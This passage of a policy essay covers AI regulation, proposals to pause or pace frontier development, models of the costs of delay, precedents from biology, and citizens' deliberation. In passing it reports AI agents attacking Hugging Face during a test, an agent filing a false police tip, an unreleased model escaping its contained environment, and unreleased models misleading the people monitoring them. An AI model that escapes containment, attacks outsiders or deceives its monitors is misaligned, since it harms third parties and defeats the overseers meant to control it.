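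Governments can also use existing law against developers. California sued OpenAI in November, four months after the attack on Hugging Face. Attorney General Rob Bonta called it one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. A court can order a company to hand over documents, which METR couldn't do, so the case may reveal more than METR's six days on site did.

Existing law is weak here because much of it applies after the harm and depends on somebody finding out. For example, the Philadelphia police didn't know about the agent's false tip for nearly three months. Similarly, a data protection regulator can't investigate a leak that nobody has noticed.

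Rules can also come too early and address the wrong problem. If Parliament had legislated on the royal commission's main worry, the law might have dealt mostly with dust. The European Commission built its 2021 proposal around systems with a particular intended purpose, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared. A law passed in 2024 could easily have required a person to approve every action an agent takes. In Yan's experiment, people with that power often approved the wrong actions, so the law would have required a weak safeguard and might have made companies feel they had done enough.

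Even the European postponement has a reasonable defence. The Commission argued that the technical standards companies need to comply weren't ready. Businesses had also asked for more time, and both reasons may have played a part.

But these objections are much weaker against rules that only require companies to share what they know. Legislators don't have to predict the effects of agents to require that a company report break-ins, protect employees who speak up or let an inspector read its logs. Such rules can fail too, for instance by giving officials too many trivial reports to read, but raising a reporting threshold is easier than rebuilding an industry. Collingridge's advice to favour mistakes that are easy to correct applies to laws as well as machines, which suggests passing disclosure rules early and waiting longer before setting rules for how agents must work.

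### Slow adoption outside the companies, fast use inside

Another reply is that the law has more time than the time horizon suggests. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue that human and organisational change, more than capability, will set the pace of AI's effects. They call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. But a hospital that buys an agent capable of five months' work still has to rewrite its procedures, retrain its staff and decide who signs off on what. If the three researchers are right, a 22-fold increase in the time horizon could bring a much smaller change for patients.

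This is plausible for most organisations. Naam estimated that agents do ordinary work far less reliably than the benchmarks implied, even inside Google and OpenAI. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan still want institutional reform now, and they regard society's resilience as the most neglected defence against AI's risks.

AI companies don't wait for anybody else to adopt their products, because they build the models, decide when to use them and employ people who are keen to try them. The speed-up that METR found came from models that Anthropic had not released. Staff who used the most capable one said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice what they had said a few months earlier about Claude Mythos 5. Those figures come from informal polls and interviews, and people are poor judges of their own productivity. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that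 its engineers produced eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026, but adds that this almost certainly overstates the real gain. METR's comparison of test scores is better evidence. It found that scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before.

Kapoor and his colleagues take the automation of AI research seriously, but they don't assume it will lead to superintelligence. METR's findings are compatible with their view, since most of the speed-up at Anthropic came from AI helping human researchers rather than working alone. Faster research also changes little in a hospital until the hospital uses the results. So their argument may hold for the benefits of AI and for many of its ordinary harms.

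It works less well for accidents in the laboratory. Neither Hugging Face nor anyone else outside OpenAI had adopted OpenAI's research model. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too* reports that employees of the two companies told Axios in late 2026 that some unreleased models had hidden how they reached their answers or had given misleading explanations to the people monitoring them. The employees were anonymous, but Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

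Much regulation still starts when a product reaches customers. The EU's AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a system reaches the market or goes into service. A company that uses an unreleased model every day may have put it into service, but a test like the one that led to the Hugging Face attack looks much more like research. The British committee wants its safeguards to apply during development, which would cover such a test if Parliament passed the bill and the company ran the test in Britain.

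## Arguments for and against slowing or pausing development

The British committee wants a regulator to be able to pause high-risk training, which would require someone to decide when to do so. People who agree that AI is moving too fast can disagree sharply about whether to pause development or pace it. A pause halts a defined kind of AI development for a set time or until a condition is met. Pacing slows the rate of capability gains without halting them. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz reports that the AI safety researcher Daniel Eth compares a pause to stepping on the brakes, and pacing to not bolting a rocket engine onto the car.

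### What each proposal would stop

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangerous technologies, published an open letter asking every AI company to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories wanted developers to use the time to agree on safety rules, and wanted governments to step in if companies refused. No leading developer stopped, and Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, announced his own AI company about four months later.

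In October 2025, the institute organised a shorter statement about superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at essentially all intellectual work. Its signatories, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for a ban on developing it until there was both broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and strong public support.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Anthropic's chief executive called for pacing development, which he wrote "does not mean halting model training or technical progress" (Amodei, 2026). He wanted embedded evaluators in every frontier developer, agreed limits among companies in democratic countries, and eventually an agreement that included China. In the November sequel, Amodei called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and set out principles for a law. Under these principles, authorities could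 block models whose safeguards had not kept up with their abilities, and companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went much further in September with the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The bill would permanently ban developing or deploying superintelligence, according to TheWrap. Reason magazine reported that it would also outlaw systems with certain "precursor" traits and pause advanced AI development. Congress has not passed it.

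Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wants the United States to halt AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*).

| Proposal | What would stop | For how long | What would end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, 2023 | Training of models more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months | The passing of time, ideally with safety rules in place |
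| Superintelligence statement, 2025 | Development of superintelligence | No fixed term | Scientific agreement on safety, and public support |
| Amodei, 2026 | Use of each much stronger model to build the next | 60 to 90 days per model, or longer if an agency says so | The end of the wait |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, 2026 | Superintelligence and its listed precursors | Permanently | A new law |
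| Lifland, 2026 | AI research and development | Until talks succeed or fail | A deal with China, or China's clear refusal |

### How company leaders and the president responded

Other company leaders reacted warmly to Amodei's September essay. Sam Altman agreed that OpenAI should pace itself and wrote that progress "should be slower than it otherwise could be" because safety measures have costs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*. Musk replied, "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither man endorsed the full plan.

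President Trump said the warnings were exaggerated and that "whoever wins AI, wins". He then wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, according to WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). Two weeks later, he signed the voluntary accord with AI companies. His adviser David Sacks told the companies to "go ahead" and slow down if their unreleased models frightened them, but to stop pretending they needed permission.

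Sacks has a point about what a company can do with its own models. OpenAI had already paused frontier training in August, after an unreleased model escaped the closed environment meant to contain it (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). The company says it also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, at a "real competitive cost". Anthropic moved the main training run for its next model from November to January.

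But one company can't slow another down, and OpenAI complains that it makes these decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards. On 30 November, it proposed shared limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to people (NDTV Profit, *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*, 2026). Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before crossing each threshold. OpenAI would set the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. In the post proposing these limits, OpenAI also called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" (Landymore, *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, 2026).

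### What the extra time would be for

Amodei thinks the six-month pause proposed in the 2023 letter made little sense because researchers couldn't have done much with the time. Models at the time could barely act as agents or deceive anyone, so studying their dangers was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways researchers can examine, and he believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk. METR judged that Anthropic's models posed little risk in July mainly because their abilities were limited. This gives him some support, since that protection weakens with each new model.

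People who signed the 2023 letter can reply that countries take years to negotiate agreements, so it was better to start before the danger was obvious.

Modest evidence suggests that companies use the time from a delay well. Anthropic says its delay helped it move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. However, Anthropic counted these fixes itself, and patching a server is much easier than making a model reliably keep to its mandate.

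Slowing down would also give legislators time to catch up and people like Mr Okafor a chance to say what they will accept. A delay keeps the choice open while the technology is still fairly easy to change, though it doesn't obtain anyone's consent. But someone with a fatal illness can't wait, and nobody has asked whether she consents to the delay.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, simulated how long the waiting period in Amodei's measures would delay superintelligence. In their simulation, a 60-day wait after each new model postponed superintelligence by 126 days, and the 14-day wait that Anthropic has adopted as an experiment postponed it by 37 days. The delay is fairly small because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. If six more generations of models were needed and all research stopped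 during each 60-day wait, the delay would be 360 days, nearly three times as long.

Lifland's estimates are similar to Gould and Bostock's but do not independently confirm them, because Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's model. Lifland expects a wait of 60 to 90 days to delay AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. He estimates that Anthropic's six-week postponement of a training run delays dangerous capabilities by two or three days, though he thinks this figure is slightly too low.

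These figures fall well short of the year or two Amodei hopes for. If the simulated delay grew in proportion to the wait, a one-year delay would require waiting nearly six months after each model. Four months is also only a quarter as long as the European Union's recent postponement of its rules for high-risk AI.

The mathematician Olle Häggström compared Amodei's plan to slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. After reading the plan's sequel, he wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) that he should have said 85 instead of 50. He thinks the driver has to stop the car, which is clearly right if the cliff is close and nobody can see it coming. Amodei argues that careful developers can see enough to steer, and that they would stop if they came to believe otherwise.

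### Rival countries

The most common objection is that China would take the lead. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that if Congress rushed to regulate AI, "we will lose the race to China". Amodei shares some of this worry and gives it as a reason to reject a pause. In June, Anthropic made the same objection to a company pausing alone, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*.

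How long a country can safely slow down depends on how far ahead it is. If American companies are six months ahead, a four-month delay leaves them two months ahead, provided nobody steals their models and China doesn't speed up. Observers disagree about the size of the lead. TheWrap describes the two countries as nearly even, while Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thinks China is too far behind for a slowdown to matter much. Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe would take many years of slowdown, far longer than any plausible lead, so he sees no way to avoid a deal with China.

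Amodei says that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic advantage. He also wants tighter controls on the sale of advanced chips to China, to protect the American lead during a slowdown. These controls make it harder to persuade China to accept a deal. The Chinese newspaper Global Times described his plan as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance.

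The New Indian Express column *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a model of a race between two countries, built by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In one outcome, the leader pauses and the country behind uses the pause to overtake it. According to the column, the model suggests that the country behind will stop doing this if it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, but not if its chips are cut off. That would make sharing evidence of accidents with China more useful than it looks. The two governments have at least agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents.

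The fear of losing the race also makes sense only if the winner will control what it builds. The objection is serious if people can control a superintelligent AI, because the winner could gain enormous power, but if nobody can, it matters much less which country finishes first. So Johnson and Häggström disagree more about how likely a developer is to lose control than about China.

### Progress stored up during a pause

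A pause could also end with a sudden jump in AI capability. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, calls one version of this a hardware overhang. Suppose the computing power available for training doubles every six months, and a law bans large training runs for a year but lets companies keep buying chips. The first run after the ban could use four times as much computing power as the last one before it. Developers would skip the models in between, and society would lose the chance to learn from their smaller failures.

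The jump after a pause should leave AI no further ahead than it would have been without one, so people would still have had a safer year. A long pause would also discourage companies from buying chips they couldn't use. But a short one might not, because companies such as Anthropic have already ordered much of their capacity. The chips would keep arriving, and researchers would keep having ideas. Anthropic's six-week postponement probably gains so few days because the company's research likewise continues in the meantime.

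Two rules could limit a jump in AI capabilities after a pause. Lifland would cap the computing power that companies use for AI research, rather than only delay particular training runs. Regulators could also limit how much larger each new model may be once a pause ends. Both rules would be more intrusive than a ban on large training runs, because officials would have to know a lot about what happens inside a company between models.

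### Who would set the pace

Amodei wants frontier developers to coordinate on limits, and says some kinds of coordination would need government support because of competition law. Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller AI company Cohere, objected that "a small group of commercially aligned companies" shouldn't write the rules behind an antitrust waiver. Companies that agree to limit their products are usually called a cartel, and the public has good reason to be suspicious when companies ask for permission to form one.

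Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that Anthropic's June call for a pause came days after the company had reportedly filed for its share listing. An analyst told TheWrap that investors were being asked to pay for Anthropic's reputation for safety, and that an essay like Amodei's strengthened it. This financial interest is a reason to check his claims carefully, but it isn't evidence that a slower pace would be worse for everybody else.

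A 60-day wait before using a new model for research could weaken the leading company by giving a rival two months behind time to catch up. Safety paperwork is more likely than a waiting period to protect large companies, because a company with thousands of staff can handle it more easily than a start-up. Amodei would apply his rules only to companies at or near the frontier, which helps start-ups but not a company like Cohere if it wants to join the leaders.

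The best answer to Gomez is to give the decision to a public authority. OpenAI took that position in June, when it said that no single lab, company or interest group should decide the pace of AI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, adds that bank examiners are effective only because serious government penalties back them. Amodei's November principles partly answer this criticism, since they would let the government block training. But any agency would depend heavily on the companies for information, and their former employees may end up running it.

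### Whether anyone could verify a pause

Outsiders can't directly check even Anthropic's own delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the run begin. The delay probably happened, because Anthropic had already told investors about a delay of more than a month in its October prospectus, where lying would be illegal. METR's embedded staff may be able to confirm such delays in future.

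Checking whether another country is complying is much harder. Amodei compares a limit on self-improving AI to the Cold War treaties that capped missiles, but a satellite can count missile silos, whereas a data centre training a new model looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. The New Indian Express notes that the 1963 nuclear test ban left out underground tests because nobody could reliably detect them from a distance.

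Later treaties relied on inspectors, and an AI agreement could too. In "What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?" (2023), the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that AI chips should occasionally save a record of the model they are working on. A developer would also keep a log of its training, and inspectors would rerun parts of it to see whether the records matched. If an illegal training run used 1% of a country's chips, a random check of 300 chips would have a good chance of including at least one of them:

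1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

Inspection only works for chips that inspectors know about, so somebody would also have to track sales from the few factories that make them. Governments would have to trust that inspectors weren't stealing secrets. The equipment also isn't ready, and this year employees of frontier developers, along with Amodei, signed an open letter asking for government support to develop the tools needed to pace AI development, as Mowshowitz recounts in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

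A pause is easier to verify than pacing. An inspector who finds a very large training run during a ban has found a violation. Under Anthropic's 14-day rule, she would have to judge what the work was for, because the company may still use a new model for safety research during the wait. The same experiment could easily serve both safety research and work the rule forbids.

### The deaths a delay would cause

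AI may save a great many people, and some of them would die if it were delayed. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later.

This objection is strongest if AI would immediately end all deaths unless it killed everyone. About 62 million of the world's 8.2 billion people die each year, so 0.76% of the people now alive would die during a one-year delay. Counting only survival, the delay is justified if it lowers the chance of everyone dying by more than 0.76 percentage points.

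The exact threshold is slightly lower. If p is the risk of catastrophe without the delay, p′ is the risk after it, and d is the share of people who die while waiting, the delay improves the average person's chance of survival when

(1 − d)(1 − p′) > 1 − p

If 0.76% of people die each year and the risk of catastrophe is 20%, a one-year delay has to lower that risk by only 0.61 percentage points to be justified, because some of the people who died during the delay would have died in the catastrophe anyway. About 21 million people would die during a delay of 126 days, like the one Gould and Bostock estimate, and a cut in risk of 0.26 percentage points would always be enough to justify it.

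The test leaves out several things:

- AI might prevent only some deaths. If it eventually prevented half of them, a year's delay would cost 31 million lives and the threshold would halve. (If the benefits arrived gradually, the total would be much the same, since the delay would push the whole improvement back by a year.)
- A catastrophe that killed everyone would also prevent all future generations from existing. People who care about this will accept a much longer delay for a small cut in risk.
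- McAleese argues that superintelligence could protect people from other dangers, such as engineered diseases, so a delay would leave them exposed for longer.
- Lives can go better or worse without ending. A delay prolongs illness and poverty that AI might relieve, but it also postpones lost jobs and dangerous concentrations of power.
- Equal numbers can hide unfairness. The people who die during a delay are mostly old or ill, while a catastrophe would also take the lives of children who had no say.

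The test also assumes that waiting makes AI safer, which is the main point in dispute. If the risk starts at 20% and each year of safety work removes a fifth of what remains, the first year cuts it by 4 points. Delay is then worthwhile for eight years, until the remaining risk is too small to justify another year of deaths. But if each year removes only 2% of the remaining risk, the first year cuts it by 0.4 points and fails the test. The break-even rate is about 3%. So a person who cares only about people alive today could reasonably support a long delay or none at all, depending on how fast they think safety research is progressing. A delay could even raise the risk if it gave the lead to a more careless developer.

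### Two models of growth, risk and timing

In "The A.I. Dilemma" (2024), the economist Charles Jones considers wealth as well as survival. In his simplest model, AI raises people's consumption by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone, and society chooses when to stop using it. It should continue until

value of a year of life ÷ a year's consumption = growth rate ÷ annual risk

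Here the right side is 10. Jones puts the left side at about 6 today, and it rises as people get richer, because life becomes more valuable relative to extra consumption. How quickly it rises depends on how fast the benefit of extra money shrinks. If doubling a person's consumption always adds the same amount to her wellbeing, society should run the risk for 40 years. People would then be 55 times richer, but the accumulated risk of extinction would be 33%. If the benefit shrinks faster, with what economists call a risk aversion of 2, society should stop after four and a half years. People would be 57% richer, and the accumulated risk would be about 4%.

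The philosopher Nick Bostrom reaches more daring conclusions. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal, since everyone alive now will die without it. Suppose that people have about 40 years left on average, but would have 1,400 if AI stopped them from ageing. Launching superintelligence then increases their life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%, because

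(1 − 0.97) × 1,400 ≈ 40

That figure compares launching now with never launching, so it doesn't show that anybody should hurry while the risk is high. Bostrom's fuller models let safety improve over time. Under many of the assumptions he tries, it is best to move quickly until the technology is nearly ready and then pause briefly before using it fully. He also warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good.

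The two models agree more than their conclusions suggest. When Jones assumes that AI will also lengthen people's lives, the risk that society should accept rises sharply, because extra years keep their value better than extra money does. So in both models, the strongest reason to take large risks is longer life, and someone who doubts that AI will deliver it soon should be much more cautious. Jones's simple model is less useful than Bostrom's for deciding about a pause because it leaves out safety research, so waiting can't make the technology any safer.

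Bostrom's estimates count only people who already exist, and *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* begins with his warning that other important factors would affect the best timing. Häggström calls the case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances. Another weakness of the surgery comparison is that a surgeon needs the patient's consent. A patient may refuse a good bet because she would rather see her grandchildren grow up than gamble on living for centuries, but a company that launches superintelligence takes that gamble for everyone.

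### Two pauses in biology

Biologists have paused promising research before. In July 1974, Paul Berg and ten other American scientists asked colleagues around the world to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They feared, for example, that bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape from a laboratory. As far as anyone knows, nearly all researchers complied.

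The moratorium ended after about seven months. In February 1975, roughly 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed on rules that required stricter precautions for riskier experiments. Some experiments would use weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside the laboratory, and the most dangerous experiments remained off limits. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much American medical research, issued official guidelines the following year.

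Hardly any commercial money was at stake in the moratorium on recombinant DNA research. Stanford University applied for a patent on the technique during the moratorium, but Genentech, the company that did most to commercialize it, wasn't founded until April 1976. Scientists who waited lost a few months of work and perhaps the chance to publish first, but none of them owed billions of dollars to a supplier.

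The second pause began in October 2014, after accidents with anthrax and bird flu in American government laboratories. The White House stopped new federal funding for gain-of-function experiments that could make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or help them spread between mammals. Officials halted 21 projects and later exempted ten. The pause ended in December 2017, when the government adopted a procedure for experts to review such experiments before it funded them.

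The sums were again small. If each of the 21 projects received $1 million a year, which is generous for an ordinary NIH grant, the pause affected $21 million of work a year. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together will invest that much every 15 minutes or so this year.

Both pauses were also easier to enforce than an AI pause would be. Many of the biologists depended on the same public funder and gained little from work they didn't publish. Frontier developers raise their own money and can profit from models that outsiders never see. Even in biology, officials could only ask privately funded researchers to join the funding pause.

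When each pause ended, the biologists and officials replaced it with rules or a review procedure. The Asilomar rules lasted in substance for years, and the NIH relaxed its version as the feared accidents did not happen. The 2017 procedure was less successful. Officials used it to review only a handful of projects, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered new restrictions on funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. Anthropic's current delay has a weaker exit condition than either pause had, because it ends when the company is satisfied with its own progress.

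## What a public deliberation would have to decide, and how it could be run

Scientists and officials controlled both of biology's pauses, but Cambridge, Massachusetts, gave its residents a say. In July 1976, the city council asked Harvard and MIT to hold off on the riskier recombinant DNA experiments while a board of residents reviewed them. The board included a nurse, a structural engineer and the owner of a heating-oil business, and none of its members worked on recombinant DNA. They questioned scientists on both sides for about four months, then recommended letting the research go ahead with somewhat stricter precautions than the NIH required. The council made their recommendation law in February 1977.

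This was an early example of public deliberation: organised, informed discussion among citizens meant to guide a public decision. Long-horizon agents raise wider questions than the Cambridge board's, which concerned laboratories in one city. Most people's only chance to comment on them has been through opinion polls.

### What Americans tell pollsters

In an AP-NORC poll, 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). About three quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans said it was developing too fast. Around eight in ten adults thought it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while just under half said the same about competing with China.

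Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) reported that in July 2023, 72% of voters already preferred to slow AI development and 8% to speed it up. A think tank that favours caution commissioned that poll, which asked a different question, so the two results don't show that concern has fallen.

People agree much less about who should oversee AI. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* found in December 2025 that eight in ten voters wanted careful development, but they split almost evenly over whether the technology industry (28%), state governments (26%) or Congress (24%) should oversee it. Rose (2026), in *Toward Representative AI Governance*, concludes that Americans urgently want action but don't trust existing institutions to take it.

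Polls also leave out trade-offs. A person who answers "too fast" doesn't have to say what should slow down, or whether she would accept medical treatments arriving later as a result. Current proposals range from a 14-day wait to a permanent ban, and supporters of any of them could cite the 64%.

### Six questions a public could answer

Six questions cover most of the ethical problems with long-horizon agents. Each involves both facts that experts can investigate and a choice about values that their expertise doesn't settle.

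| Question | What experts can establish | What the public has to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Which goals may people delegate for days? | How often agents finish such jobs, and how they fail | How reliable an agent must be for each kind of work |
| Which acts always need a person? | Which acts are irreversible, and how many harmful requests reviewers catch | Which decisions people should make even if an agent would do as well |
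| What risks may agents impose on outsiders? | How likely each harm is, and who bears it | What counts as a fair exchange, and when to require consent |
| Who shares the gains? | Whose income rises or falls, and by how much | What the winners owe the losers |
| What evidence should trigger a stop? | How probable the danger is, given the evidence | How much worse a missed danger is than a false alarm |
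| Who decides? | Who has the knowledge to act in time | Who has the right to decide, and who can overrule them |

A panel that decides which acts need human approval should also give its reason, because the reason affects how much reviewers' mistakes matter. They matter a great deal if the aim is to prevent harm. People in Yan's experiment often approved actions they should have stopped, so a technical block or a day's delay might work better. Reviewers' mistakes matter less if the panel requires approval because it thinks a family is owed a human decision before losing its housing benefit.

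The choice about stopping can be made fairly precise. Suppose a false alarm costs F, a missed danger costs M, and experts put the probability of real danger at p. Stopping is the better bet when

p × M > (1 − p) × F, or p > F / (F + M)

If a panel decides that missing a real danger is 20 times as bad as stopping for nothing, officials should stop once the probability of danger passes 1/21, or about 5%. If the panel decides it is three times as bad, they should wait until the probability reaches 25%. AI experts can debate the probability, but their expertise gives them no special authority to decide how much worse one mistake is than the other.

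The division isn't always this clear. A figure such as £50,000 for the harm of exposing somebody's illness depends on a judgment about what privacy is worth, even though it looks like a fact in a spreadsheet. Experts also choose what to measure. METR's tasks measure whether an agent finished a job, but wouldn't show whether it annoyed a stranger in the process. A panel therefore needs the power to ask for evidence that nobody has collected.

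*What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* (Xiyue, 2026) suggests a sensible way to divide decisions between citizens and specialists. Citizens are well placed to say what risks are acceptable, to set limits in advance on what officials may do in an emergency, and to judge afterwards whether officials kept to them. Working out why 700 agents are attacking a server requires specialists and may require secret information. On that view, a citizens' panel couldn't have handled the Hugging Face incident, but it could have decided beforehand who had to stop the tests after a security alert.

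### How a deliberation works

There are two common forms. A deliberative poll brings together several hundred people for a few days at most and ends with a survey. The political scientist James Fishkin developed it in the 1980s to find out what a representative sample of the public would think if it had the time and resources to consider an issue properly, as *DeliberationBench* (2026) explains. A citizens' assembly is usually smaller, meets over several weekends and ends with recommendations. Both follow roughly the same steps:

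1. Organisers write to randomly chosen people, then draw a group from those who reply so that it matches the population in age, sex, education and so on. For an assembly on AI in French-speaking Switzerland, the EPFL AI Center started with 7,000 random addresses from the Federal Statistical Office and ended with 40 people. People who reply are probably keener on the subject than those who don't, so it helps to balance the group by opinion too.
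2. Participants read or watch a briefing that advisers on opposing sides have checked.
3. They discuss it in small groups, usually with a moderator, and agree on questions for experts who disagree with each other.
4. They answer the same questionnaire before and after. A control group, which doesn't deliberate, answers it twice as well.
5. Whoever commissioned the exercise replies in public by a fixed date, accepting each recommendation or giving reasons for rejecting it.

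The control group matters because opinions can change for reasons other than deliberation, such as news of a rogue agent. The effect of deliberation is the participants' change minus the control group's change. If support for a rule rises from 40% to 55% among participants and from 40% to 44% in the control group, deliberation accounts for about 11 points. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, which Fishkin directs, used two control groups in a poll of more than 700 Californians on the future of their state. Only one received the video briefing, so the researchers could separate the effect of information from that of discussion.

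Studies that *DeliberationBench* cites found that participants learn measurably, their average opinion often shifts substantially, and they can become less polarised on complicated policies. Fishkin and his colleagues did much of this research on their own method, so the findings call for some caution. Participants' new opinions also aren't necessarily better, particularly if the briefing left something out.

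### What people have said about AI agents

In the deliberation closest to this subject, 503 people in the United States and India discussed AI agents online in November 2025. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that six companies helped organise it, namely Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft. Academics and non-profits checked the briefing for balance. Participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of them in medicine and finance, but became more open to these uses if the agent protected their privacy and had safeguards such as asking for approval before the final step. According to Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*, they also wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent, and preferred one that asked about their culture to one that guessed it from their location or language.

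A survey of more than a thousand people around the world informed the forum, and its results were similar to the forum's. About eight in ten preferred agents that ask permission in high-stakes settings, even if that made them slower, according to the Collective Intelligence Project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)*. Most held the builders mainly accountable for what agents do, ahead of users and regulators.

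Both groups placed a lot of trust in approval, which works poorly when people have to give it all day. Their preference may still be right, but a panel should see the evidence on approval fatigue before it recommends more approvals. The forum's guiding questions were also about how people should use agents and where users see the most value, but Mr Okafor wasn't a user. The forum therefore produced useful views on which goals to delegate and which actions need a person, but much less on outsiders, the gains, when to stop, or who decides.

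Meta's own forums have the same limit. In October 2023, 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed how chatbots should give advice and interact with people. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports that most participants would let a chatbot use past conversations or seem human, provided that people knew about it. A year later, the forum discussed how proactive and personal agents should be. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab ran it as five separate deliberations in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey, with nearly 900 participants and a control group of 1,033. Participants again supported agents that remember earlier conversations, especially if users could control this.

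Public bodies have asked broader questions. The 40 people in the Swiss assembly made 20 proposals centred on privacy, transparency and meaningful human control, according to the EPFL AI Center's *Citizen's Assembly on AI*. In October 2025, Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* put the contents of a Colorado law on AI in jobs, healthcare and housing to 202 Americans and another 52 people from Colorado. Because the samples were small, the margin of error was about 7 points for the national group and 14 for Colorado.

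California has run the largest state exercise. It opened a questionnaire on AI and work to every resident from May to July 2026, then held small-group discussions, according to Engaged California's *Impact of AI on work* (2026).

 

Engaged California's *What we heard* reports that more than 2,700 Californians took part in all. The three themes with the most support were holding AI companies accountable for harm, protecting people and the environment from AI's demand for resources, and setting rules for where and how people can use AI safely (*Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities*, 2026). Because participants chose to sign up, their views may differ a lot from other Californians', and having more volunteers doesn't fix that. An executive order tells departments to incorporate the findings, but only "to the extent practicable" (Cosio Moreno and Krumrei,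 *California wants to hear from you*, 2026).

### Whether deliberation changes policy

Ireland is the usual example of a successful citizens' assembly. In 2016 and 2017, 99 randomly chosen citizens and a judge spent five weekends discussing abortion, which the constitution banned in nearly all cases. Of those who voted, 64% wanted to allow it without restriction as to reason, which went further than most politicians had dared to go. A parliamentary committee examined the report, and in May 2018, 66% of voters repealed the ban. Opinion had been shifting for years, so the assembly may have done more to persuade politicians to hold the vote than to persuade voters. Voters don't always approve proposals that come out of an assembly. In March 2024, they heavily rejected two amendments that grew out of a later one, after the government had changed the assembly's wording. An Irish parliamentary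 committee has now recommended an assembly on AI, according to Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

The French government only partly kept its promise to the country's climate convention. From October 2019, 150 citizens met for seven long weekends and produced 149 proposals, which President Macron had promised to pass on "without filter". He immediately rejected three, including a tax on dividends, and his government weakened many others. The members later rated the government's treatment of their work 3.3 out of 10. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, an essay in favour of such assemblies, says that more than 60% of the proposals are now in policy, while the news site Reporterre found that the government had adopted only about 10% unchanged by 2021. Much of the gap probably depends on whether weakened proposals are counted.

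Britain's "GM Nation?" debate of 2003 took place while companies were seeking approval to grow genetically modified crops. It drew about 37,000 questionnaires and included more than 600 local meetings, and 54% of questionnaire respondents never wanted to see the crops grown in Britain. Anyone could take part, so people with strong views probably dominated. The debate also closed before the results of the government's farm trials came out. In March 2004, ministers approved one type of maize with conditions, and its maker, Bayer, soon dropped it as uneconomic.

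The opponents got most of what they wanted, but supermarkets had already dropped GM ingredients, which may have mattered more than the debate. A public debate about AI agents is unlikely to get similar help from businesses, because they are eager to buy the agents.

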